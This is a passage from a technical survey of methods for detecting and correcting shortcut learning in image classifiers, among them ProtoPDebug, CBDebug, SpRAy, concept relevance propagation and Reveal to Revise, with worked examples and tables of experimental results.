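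The user gives the rule "never use the colour of the cube", which sets the mask to 1 for the colour cells in the first row. Of these, only "grey" affects the score. With three classes and a weight of w on the "grey" cell, the derivative in the penalty is w·(1 − 3p), or about -4.1 for w = 3 and p = 0.79. The penalty is the square of this, about 17. Training can remove the penalty by lowering w to 0, but the image would then score -1, so the task loss raises the weights on the shapes. With 2.5 points each for the cube and the cylinder, the score is 2 again, whatever the cube's colour.

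The broader rule "never use grey" masks the "grey" cell in every row. In the toy model, these three cells have the same derivative, so the penalty triples. Like a penalty along a concept direction, this one would also apply to an image with no grey object, because the cells exist even when they contain 0.

The user can instead mark what the model should use. The target is 1 for "large" and "cube" in the first row and for "large" and "cylinder" in the second, and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these targets and the attributions. In this example it is 11, with 9 from "grey" and 2 from the two "large" cells, which the model does not use.

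### What each kind of feedback could fix

Stammer and colleagues compared their neuro-symbolic model with an image-only network, giving both simulated feedback that marked the right evidence. The image-only network received masks over the objects that define the class, and the neuro-symbolic model received the true class rules. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts, and some of its class rules involve positions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

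| Model | CLEVR-Hans3: validation | CLEVR-Hans3: test | CLEVR-Hans7: validation | CLEVR-Hans7: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Image-only, corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neuro-symbolic | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neuro-symbolic, corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, feedback on the image made the maps clearly highlight the relevant objects but raised test accuracy by only half a point. The masks directed the network to the cube, where the shortcut was. Feedback on the table raised accuracy by almost ten points. The difference was smaller on CLEVR-Hans7, where image feedback raised accuracy by nearly five points and table feedback by four. The researchers suggest that the shortcuts there were weaker because, with more classes, more images outside class 1 contain a large grey cube.

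The neuro-symbolic model's lead before correction is harder to interpret, because its first network was trained on labelled objects and the image-only network was not. The neuro-symbolic model's 81.7% accuracy still shows that a symbolic table does not prevent shortcuts. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) also found that another neuro-symbolic model did worse on the CLEVR-Hans test images than on the validation images.

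A user who knows the complete class rules could program them directly, so the more realistic test is the single rule "never use grey". This rule raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%. But average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%, even though the rule was correct. Perhaps the network had used the absence of a grey cube to rule out class 1.

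In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) use CLEVR-Hans to test a method that uses no user feedback. One network selects a few concepts that support the right class, another selects misleading ones, and a classifier learns to answer correctly from the first selection and to avoid wrong answers on the second. They report that this reduces the effect of shortcuts, although they did not design the method for that purpose.

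### Concepts that do not mean what their names say

Feedback on a table works only if the "grey" column represents grey. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that symbolic explanations can be faithful to the reasoning over symbols without explaining how a neural network produced those symbols. Stammer and colleagues trained their first network on labelled objects, but many neuro-symbolic models learn their concepts only from the final labels and a given logical rule.

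Such a model can satisfy the rule with the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut and defines it as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. In the paper's example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should. If developers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance can drive into pedestrians.

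A reasoning shortcut could also make a sensible correction harmful. If a user told this model not to rely on red lights, the penalty would suppress its response to pedestrians.

The number of possible reasoning shortcuts depends on the rule:

number of shortcuts = Σα 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

Here g is a combination of true concepts, α is a mapping from true to predicted concepts, and β is the rule that turns concepts into a label. The bracket equals 1 if the mapping gives the right label every time. Subtracting 1 excludes the correct mapping.

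The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" uses two concepts, which can combine in four ways. The model must map "neither" to itself, but it can map each of the other three combinations to any of those three. That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. More images would not help, because all four combinations are already in the data. If the rule gave each combination its own label, only the correct mapping would remain.

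### Extra supervision for the concepts

One remedy is to restrict the architecture so that it predicts each concept from its own part of the image. In the traffic example, this removes all 26 shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested it on adding two handwritten digits, with all combinations in the training data. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model until they fit the labels almost perfectly. None of the restricted models had a reasoning shortcut, compared with 83–100% of the unrestricted ones, depending on the kind. But the developer has to know which part of the image contains which object, which is easy for two separate digits and hard for a street scene.

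The restriction also fails when the training data omit many combinations. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the models can swap the meanings of digits without getting any sum wrong. The table shows F1 scores (%) for the digits with the architectural restriction in place. "Some digit labels" means labels for every 4 and 9, and the entropy penalty encourages the model to use all ten digits. DeepProbLog derives the label from the predicted concepts by logic, while the other two methods penalize violations of the rule.

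| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Digit labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

With training on sums only, the F1 scores for the sums were 85–99%, so a developer who checked only the final answers could have missed that almost all the digits were wrong. Another remedy, training on both the sums and the products of the digits, worked for all three methods. In a separate experiment, it raised the digit scores from near zero with sums alone to at least 98%, but most real tasks don't have such a convenient second task.

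On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's average concept score from 39.4% to 60.5%, but its score for the driving decisions fell from 71.4% to 68.2%.

Labels for a few well-chosen examples can sometimes replace labels for many. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) create a prototype for each concept by averaging the network's internal representations of the images labelled with it. The model then assigns concepts to a new image by its distance to the prototypes. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% to 96%. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached 55%. On driving scenes, however, 126 labelled images raised the score only from 8% to 16%, with large variation between runs. The method assumes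 that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is much less likely for "obstacle on the road" than for "the digit 4".

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn that ruling out every reasoning shortcut may require labels for all combinations of concepts. To reduce the number of labels needed, they recommend asking people about the concepts on which several equally accurate models disagree. Large pretrained models could supply the labels instead, but they sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong. Developers can also check the rules before training, using the algorithm Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) present in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. It determines whether a set of rules allows only the intended concepts and, if not, adds rules until it does. The check is coNP-complete, so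 it may become impractical for large sets of rules.

If a model also learns how to use its concepts, as the Set Transformer does, its developer needs to give feedback on that use as well as concept labels. According to the 2025 overview, such models can learn accurate concepts but the wrong rule. This happened on CLEVR-Hans, where the first network had learned to recognize grey but the second wrongly relied on it.

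### Correcting the concepts and the rules in conversation

In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) collect both kinds of feedback in one dialogue. Their program learns to recognise types of toy truck in a simulated environment. At first, it has no concepts of the types and recognises truck parts unreliably. When it wrongly calls something a dump truck, the teacher gives the right type and asks why it answered "dump truck". The program may answer that it saw a dumper and point to where it saw it.

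If the part is not a dumper, the teacher rejects it, and the program stores that image region as a negative example of a dumper. If the part is a dumper but other trucks have one too, the teacher explains the difference with a general rule, for example that the two types of truck have different cabins. The program uses probabilistic reasoning to combine these rules with its visual estimates. New examples and rules affect its next answer, whereas the method of Stammer and colleagues requires training a network further.

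Park and colleagues counted mistakes over 120 trucks and averaged the results over 30 runs. With four types that differed only in their load, rules reduced mistakes compared with labels alone, and corrections to the explanations reduced them further. With five types that differed in load and cabin, the results depended on how well the program recognised parts at the start. When recognition was poor, rules without corrections led to more mistakes than labels alone, because the program applied correct rules to parts it had misidentified. Rules with corrections led to slightly fewer mistakes than labels alone. When recognition was good, the corrections made no statistically significant difference.

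As in discriminative feature feedback, the teacher responds only to wrong answers, so a shortcut that gives right answers goes uncorrected.

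## Removing concepts and retraining concept bottleneck and prototype models

A concept bottleneck model scores human-readable concepts and predicts the label from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer. A user can therefore remove an unwanted concept by setting its weights to zero, without retraining.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) tested removing concepts on ten tasks in which a class appeared in different surroundings in the training and test images. In one task, where tables were photographed with dogs, the weight of "dog" was set to zero for the class "table". Such edits achieved almost half the improvement of fine-tuning on images from the test setting. PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches called prototypes, allows a similar edit. It finds each prototype's strongest match anywhere in the image and adds up these matches using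 non-negative weights (*MedicalPatchNet*, 2025). *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) showed that people could correct the model by disabling undesired prototypes.

### Two ways deletion fails

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out that after a concept is deleted, the remaining concepts may still carry some of its information, and a model that relied heavily on it may have little else to use.

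Suppose a model classifies a bird as a waterbird if the following score is positive:

2·sea + 1·beach + 0.5·hooked beak − 0.8,

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 otherwise. A land bird on the coast, with sea and beach but no hooked beak, scores 2.2, so the model misclassifies it. Deleting "sea" lowers the score to 0.2, which is still positive because "beach" occurs in the same pictures. Deleting "beach" as well brings it to -0.8, but a waterbird with a hooked beak then scores only -0.3. The model now classifies every bird as a land bird.

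The next step is to retrain the model without the deleted concepts. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses influence functions to approximate the result with less computation. But ordinary retraining uses the same biased data, so any remaining concept that reveals the background is still useful to the model.

### ProtoPDebug: keeping a rejected prototype from returning

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced ProtoPDebug for ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network. ProtoPNet converts an image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. It compares each vector q with each learned prototype p using the activation

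act(p, q) = log(‖p − q‖² + 1) − log(‖p − q‖² + ε),

where ε is a very small number. The activation is high when the two vectors are close. With ε = 10⁻⁸, it is 18.4 for identical vectors, 4.6 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a distance of 1. Each prototype belongs to one class, and the network computes class scores from the highest activation of each prototype in the image.

In each round of ProtoPDebug, the user sees the training images that activate a prototype most, with the matching region highlighted. If the region shows a shortcut, the software cuts it out and adds its vector to a set F of forbidden concepts. The user can forbid it for one class or for all. The user can also put good regions into a set V of concepts to keep. The software then fine-tunes the network with

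total loss = L + λf · (1/K) Σy max act(p, f) − λr · (1/K) Σy min act(p, v),

where L is ProtoPNet's usual loss, K is the number of classes, and p, f and v range over the prototypes, forbidden concepts and valid concepts of class y. The second term, the forgetting loss, penalizes the strongest match between a prototype and a forbidden concept. The last term, the remembering loss, rewards prototypes for matching the valid concepts.

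Unlike the forgetting loss, FIND disables text features and retrains only the final layer. Bontempelli and colleagues found that disabling prototypes would not have worked in their bird experiment, where both prototypes of a class had learned the same coloured square. When they added a loss that pushed the two apart, one still matched the square and the other matched nothing useful.

In that experiment, three of five bird species had a square of a particular colour at a random position in every training image, but not in the test images. ProtoPDebug received one example of each square to forbid across all images, and it performed as well as a network trained without squares. A competing method, IAIA-BL, penalizes prototypes for matching pixels outside a mask, and each mask applies to only one image. With three masks, IAIA-BL did no better than the uncorrected network, and even with masks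 for all the training images it still performed worse than ProtoPDebug.

### Ten laypeople per round

Bontempelli and colleagues also tested ProtoPDebug with real users and natural backgrounds. They trained a network on the 20 of 200 bird species most affected by background and corrected the five worst. In each round, ten new participants from an online platform saw highlighted patches and said whether each covered part of the bird or only background. The software treated a patch as a shortcut if at least 80% of participants chose background. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed with one another 96% of the time.

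They identified 19 of 97 patches as background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. Corrections sometimes exposed new shortcuts, such as the sea for one species. Average F1 for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and the share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Two species gained 0.26 in F1 and another only 0.01, and the gains would probably be smaller for species less affected by background.

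The second real task was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with test images from different collections than the training images. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and marked only obvious faults, such as prototypes that matched areas outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over the correction rounds. Without the remembering loss in the last two rounds, F1 reached only 0.40, so part of the improvement came from specifying what the network should keep.

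### CBDebug: from rejected concepts to sample labels

ProtoPDebug changes what the prototypes match but leaves the training data unchanged, so other background features still predict the label. CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, changes the data instead. It first labels the samples with the model's own concept scores.

If a user rejects the concepts "beach", "harbor" and "bamboo" in a model trained on the 4,795 images of Waterbirds, the software records the three concept scores for every image, so three human judgements produce 14,385 scores. These scores serve the same purpose as artifact labels, but they are graded and include the model's errors.

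The second step weights the samples so that the rejected concepts no longer predict the class. It uses permutation weighting, which Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019) introduced in *Permutation Weighting* to estimate the effects of treatments. In ordinary medical records, a patient's treatment often depends on age or health. The weights make the records resemble a randomized trial, where it does not. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, applied the method to shortcuts, with the class label in place of the treatment and the shortcut features in place of the patient's characteristics.

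Let y be a sample's class and v its scores on the rejected concepts. The software makes a copy of all the pairs (v, y) and randomly shuffles the class labels in the copy. It then trains a small classifier to estimate η, the probability that a given pair comes from the shuffled copy. The sample's weight is

u = η / (1 − η).

Shuffling does not change how often each class or each score occurs, but it breaks the connection between them. The pair (v, y) therefore has probability P(v)·P(y) in the shuffled data and P(v, y) in the original. The two data sets are equally large, so the odds that the pair comes from the shuffled one are

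η / (1 − η) = P(v)·P(y) / P(v, y).

Multiplying the original frequency P(v, y) by this weight gives P(v)·P(y), so the class and the scores are independent after weighting. A single shuffle can leave some correlation by chance, so CBDebug averages the weights over five shuffles. It also computes each sample's weight with a classifier that did not train on that sample.

### A worked example with four groups

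If the background is either land or water, counting can replace the classifier. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 images of waterbirds, and 74.1% of all its images have a land background. Shuffling should therefore pair about 74.1% of the waterbirds, or 825, with land. The original data contain only 56 such images, so η = 825/(825 + 56) = 0.94 and u = 825/56 = 14.7.

The last column shows the average weights that CBDebug assigned using one participant's feedback.

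| Group | Original images | Expected after shuffling | η | Exact weight u | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 953 | 0.84 | 5.18 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 0.94 | 14.73 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

In the original data, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds and 1.6% of those with land backgrounds. The exact weights bring both shares to 23%. CBDebug's average weights bring them to about 54% for water and 9% for land, so a considerable correlation between bird type and background remains. This is plausible because the method balances the model's concept scores, which measure the real background imperfectly.

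With only four groups, permutation weighting has no advantage over counting. It becomes useful when a user rejects dozens of concepts with graded scores, because counting and group DRO would both require dividing the samples into groups, many of them tiny or empty.

But weighting cannot make up for a combination that never occurs in the data, such as a malignant lesion with a plaster in the ISIC images. Zheng and Makar therefore assume that every combination that can occur after shuffling also occurs in the original data.

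### Augmenting the samples that follow the bias

Even when every combination occurs, large weights can make training unstable. With the exact weights, each waterbird on land counts as much as 54 waterbirds on water, so a few unusual photographs could have a large effect. CBDebug's third step therefore adds rejected concepts to the samples with low weights, which tend to follow the bias. It alters each sample with probability

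((u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min))^γ,

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights. With γ = 2, the value used in most of the experiments, the exact weights above would give probabilities of 100% for waterbirds on water, 93% for land birds on land, 44% for land birds on water and 0% for waterbirds on land. A larger γ would leave more of the useful land birds on water unaltered.

For PIP-Net, the software pastes in patches that strongly activate the rejected concepts. For post-hoc concept bottlenecks, whose concepts are words or phrases, it blends the photograph with a generated image of a rejected concept. The class label stays the same. The software picks the concept at random, so a waterbird on water may receive a patch of bamboo or more water.

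Finally, the software trains the model on the altered images, using the weights in the loss. This updates the whole network for PIP-Net, but only the final linear layer for post-hoc concept bottlenecks.

### Results with human feedback

Six computer science students marked spurious concepts in both kinds of model on two data sets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

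| Method | PIP-Net: Waterbirds | PIP-Net: MetaShift | Post-hoc: Waterbirds | Post-hoc: MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 | – | – |
| Weights only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Augmentation only | 75.5 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 86.3 |
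| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed the post-hoc models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the post-hoc models had learned only 10–30 concepts, compared with PIP-Net's 100–200, and so had fewer alternatives.

CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy over the original model in all four cases, by as much as 26 percentage points. The largest gain raised it only to 51.9%, about what random guessing would achieve on two classes. Results in that case also varied greatly between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and the weights alone did slightly better. The smaller gain of 7.5 points for PIP-Net on Waterbirds produced a much better classifier.

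ProtoPDebug helped ProtoPNet but not PIP-Net, possibly because the students gave feedback only once, while earlier tests of ProtoPDebug used several rounds to catch new shortcuts as they appeared. ProtoPDebug does not apply to the post-hoc models because their concept layer is frozen.

The human feedback also added less than the comparison with the original model suggests. Learning from Failure, an automatic method that needs no feedback on concepts, reached 75.4% for PIP-Net on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug scored 4.0 and 1.3 points higher, but both differences are within the variation between sessions.

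### What ordinary retraining learns instead

The most influential concepts in the post-hoc models show why ordinary retraining helped so little. On Waterbirds, "forest" and "tree" were among the top five concepts for land birds. After users removed them, ordinary retraining brought in "bamboo", another background concept. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as evidence for cats, though both are signs of an indoor photograph.

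After CBDebug, all five top concepts for land birds, such as "olive crown" and "hawk-like body", described the bird. The weights can also reduce reliance on background concepts that nobody rejected. If "bamboo" predicts land birds only because it indicates a land background, it becomes less useful once background and class are less correlated.

This effect is incomplete. The CelebA task is to tell blonde from dark hair, and gender is the shortcut. "Male face" was a top concept for dark hair before retraining and disappeared after either kind of retraining. But after CBDebug, the top five concepts for dark hair still included "mirror" and "house", which have no valid connection with hair colour.

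### Feedback from a language model

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, judge whether each concept of the post-hoc models was spurious. They told it to count a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might accompany the label only because of bias in the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the first three data sets and AUC for ISIC, both in percent.

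| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Concepts deleted | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights only | 61.9 | 84.1 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

With CBDebug, the language model's feedback gave better results than the students' on Waterbirds (58.3% against 51.9%) but worse on MetaShift (87.5% against 89.3%). These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The language model removed more concepts on average than the students did.

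The students often disagreed with each other about the post-hoc concepts. Pairs who judged the same model agreed on 51% of the concepts for Waterbirds and 45% for MetaShift, compared with 98% and 82% for PIP-Net's image patches. It may be easier to see that a patch shows only background than to decide whether a word is relevant. These results don't show that a language model could replace a specialist, because the students were not bird experts and nobody compared the language model's judgements with a dermatologist's on ISIC. On ISIC, CBDebug raised the AUC from below the 50% expected by chance to only slightly above it.

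### One verdict for the whole task

CBDebug assumes that a concept is either good for every class or bad for every class. If a user rejected a concept that responds to the ImageNet timestamp, the weights would make that concept independent of all the classes, and the augmentation would paste digits onto other objects. The model would probably get worse at recognising digital clocks, as with A-ClArC.

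ProtoPDebug avoids this problem by letting the user forbid a concept for one class only. For example, the user can forbid snow as evidence for "wolf" but still allow it for "winter". Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid repeated retraining. Their software finds many equally accurate prototype networks in advance, and the user selects among them in real time by raising objections. Enouen and Galhotra object that this method can add new concepts only by choosing patches at random.

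CBDebug's tests each had only two classes, so they do not show the drawback of judging a concept for the whole task rather than for each class. When classifying birds, for example, the background is as bad a reason for choosing "waterbird" as for choosing "land bird".

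## Reveal to Revise: a repeated cycle of finding and correcting shortcuts

A concept bottleneck or prototype network has a list of concepts that a user can read and reject. An ordinary image network has no such list, so someone has to discover a shortcut before a penalty or a concept direction can remove it. The method that Pahde and colleagues present in *Reveal to Revise* combines the search, the correction and the test in a cycle of four phases:

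| Phase | Input | Output | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Trained network and training images | Clusters of unusual explanations, or units with suspicious example images | Whether a cluster or unit shows a shortcut |
| Label and localize | Images that show the shortcut | Artifact labels, a CAV and a mask for each affected image | Whether the labels and masks are right |
| Revise | Network, images, and the CAV or masks | Corrected network | Which shortcut to remove, and by which method |
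| Re-evaluate | Corrected network, test images and masks | Accuracy on clean and poisoned test sets, and the attribution left on the artifact | Whether the correction is good enough |

The corrected network then returns to the first phase, and the cycle repeats until the search finds no more shortcuts. The revise phase can use any of several existing methods, including RRR and CDEP, which need the masks, and A-ClArC, which needs the CAV.

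### Clustering attribution maps

SpRAy searches for shortcuts by grouping the images for which a network's explanations look alike. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute an attribution map for every image of a class, shrink the maps to a common size and measure how similar each pair is. One measure, which Delzer and Bender describe, is

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²),

where h_i and h_j are two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

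The toy classifier with weights (1, 1) gives the map (1, 3) for each of two benign lesions with a plaster and (1, 0) for each of two without. With σ = 1, the similarity is 1 for two maps of the same kind and exp(−9/2) ≈ 0.01 for two of different kinds. SpRAy puts these similarities in a matrix S and computes the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. The number of eigenvalues near zero is the number of well-separated clusters. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0.02, 1 and 1, so there are two clusters.

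A classifier that ignored plasters would give all four images the map (1, 0). The eigenvalues would then be 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the same photographs would form a single cluster. The clusters therefore depend on what the network uses, not just on what the images contain.

In the horse pictures, SpRAy found that the older classifier also relied on wooden hurdles. It then found that the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, because the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers had inspected attribution maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

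ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to study the clusters of each, so Anders and colleagues rank classes by how cleanly their clusters separate. They checked the ranking by hand on 103 classes and found that a high score was a good sign of an artifact, but a very low score did not rule one out. In a test with coloured digits, one network often misclassified them as eights, but its clusters did not reveal the fault. Delzer and Bender also report that SpRAy performs poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

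A distinct cluster can also be valid. For the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 clusters showed ordinary pictures of trunks, and the third showed the shortcut, men's bare upper bodies. Automatically rejecting the most distinct cluster would have removed valid evidence, so a person has to look at the images.

### Showing what single units respond to

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) examines the network's units by passing only the selected units' share of the score back to the pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a modification of layer-wise relevance propagation. In the toy model, a benign lesion with a plaster scores 4. CRP restricted to the plaster unit would pass back 3 of these points and show which pixels they came from.

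To show what a unit represents, the method collects the images in which that unit contributed most to the prediction and hides the parts of each image the unit did not use. Selecting the images that activate the unit most is more common, but a unit can be highly active without affecting the prediction.

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine a VGG-16 network's prediction for a photograph of a watermarked safe. The example images showed that several units detected written characters. When they switched off the 20 units most relevant to the watermark, the network still recognised the safe, so it was also using other evidence. They then looked for other classes that used one of these units and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But the network also used the unit to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it would have made the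 network worse at recognising those classes, so a person has to decide where the unit counts as a shortcut.

In a user study, participants judged whether a thick black border had influenced a network's predictions. One network had learned to use the border and another had not. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance, yet these participants were the most confident. Participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study shows that CRP helps people check a suspected shortcut but doesn't test whether it helps them discover an unknown one.

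Better evidence of discovery comes from an experiment in which Pahde and colleagues trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays. Radiologists place a lead "L" beside the hand to mark the left side. The data set's creators had scaled the images so that all hands were a similar size, which made the letter larger in images of younger children. A network can therefore estimate age from the letter's size. CRP revealed units that responded to the letter, but SpRAy produced no corresponding cluster. This may be because the letter's size varies gradually, so the images do not fall into separate groups.

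Both methods still require a person to recognise the shortcut. This is difficult with brain scans, where networks can identify a patient's sex or race from features that clinicians generally cannot name. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose using correlations between attribution profiles to locate candidate regions automatically.

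### Turning a concept direction back into a mask

Once a person has confirmed a shortcut, the images from the cluster, or the example images of the unit, provide the first artifact labels. The software uses them to compute a CAV and can then locate the artifact in each image. It multiplies the activations a by the CAV v, entry by entry:

R = a ∘ v.

The entries of R add up to a · v, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Layer-wise relevance propagation carries the entries back to the pixels, and thresholding the resulting map gives a mask.

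For a benign lesion with a plaster, at (1, 3), the true plaster direction (0, 1) gives R = (0, 3), so all the attribution goes to the plaster. A misaligned CAV of (0.6, 0.8) gives R = (0.6, 2.4), so a fifth of the attribution goes to the lesion. The mask might then cover part of the lesion, and a right-reason penalty would train the network to ignore that part.

The researchers use these masks to set where RRR and CDEP apply the penalty, to cut out artifacts and paste them into test images, and to define the area where they measure the remaining attribution. Because the correction and the tests rely on the same masks, the tests can miss the effects of a faulty mask. If the masks always miss the edge of the plaster, the network can keep using the edge, but the pasted plasters will lack it and the attribution measure will not count it. Someone should check a sample of masks by eye before trusting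 the results.

### Attribution and accuracy can disagree

Pahde and colleagues tested the cycle on 25,331 ISIC images from eight classes of skin lesion. The networks relied on real plasters and, in a separate experiment, on the words "Clever Hans", which the researchers wrote into 10% of the melanoma images. To correct the networks, the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer for ten epochs. The table shows the share of attribution on the artifact and the accuracy on the poisoned test set, both in percent.

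| Network | Training | Plaster: attribution | Plaster: accuracy | Text: attribution | Text: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 45.5 | 71.5 | 76.3 | 19.1 |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 14.3 | 74.4 | 12.0 | 32.4 |
| VGG-16 | A-ClArC | 42.8 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 33.1 | 76.8 | 37.6 | 35.6 |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 30.3 | 77.1 | 16.9 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18 | A-ClArC | 32.9 | 76.2 | 38.4 | 45.3 |
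| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary | 45.6 | 80.1 | 63.9 | 30.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 34.5 | 80.1 | 24.6 | 65.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | A-ClArC | 45.7 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 79.4 |

On VGG-16, RRR reduced attribution on plasters by more than two thirds but raised accuracy by only three points. Pasted plasters can hide part of a lesion, so even a perfect correction might not have raised accuracy much further. Pasting in patches of plain skin of the same size would have shown how much of the accuracy loss came from covering the lesion.

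The last row shows the most striking disagreement between accuracy and attribution. A-ClArC raised EfficientNet's accuracy on images with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but attribution on the text also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest this is because A-ClArC does not directly penalize using the artifact.

The way these maps work suggests another possible explanation, which the experiment did not test. A map divides up the score of one class, but the prediction depends on how the scores of all the classes compare. Suppose the text adds 3 points to the score of every class, including melanoma. The map for melanoma would assign 3 points to the text, even though removing the text would not change any prediction. A-ClArC adds the artifact to images of every class, and this outcome would not increase its loss.

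A developer who judged only by attribution would have rejected A-ClArC on EfficientNet. Accuracy on the poisoned test set is the better guide because it reflects the errors the correction is supposed to prevent. But it covers only the artifacts the researchers inserted, and a network can score well while remaining sensitive to them. High attribution after a correction is therefore a reason to test the network on less obvious lesions and stronger artifacts, but it doesn't prove that the correction failed.

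The best method also varied with the data. A-ClArC barely helped VGG-16 on skin images with text, but on hand X-rays with the same kind of text it raised the network's accuracy from 13.6% to 64.7%, compared with 58.5% for RRR. For the "L" marker, A-ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.6% to 74.4%, close to the network's 76.1% on the original images.

Pahde and colleagues blame the poor results for VGG-16 on the text signal, which was too strong for retraining the last layer to overcome. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Konstantinov (2025) found that shortcut learning was spread through the whole network, with early layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and later layers mostly losing valid ones. This gives a reason to expect such failures, because retraining the last layer cannot recover valid information that earlier layers have discarded.

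### Three shortcuts in three rounds

Real data sets often contain several shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues used RRR to correct VGG-16 for skin markers (ink drawn on the skin by dermatologists), then for plasters and finally for rulers. By the third round, the loss was

total loss = L + λ₁P_marker + λ₂P_plaster + λ₃P_ruler,

where each P is the penalty for one artifact and each λ its weight.

The earlier penalties stay active because the training images still contain the earlier artifacts. If the third round penalized only reliance on rulers, the network could relearn the plaster shortcut.

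All numbers in the table are percentages.

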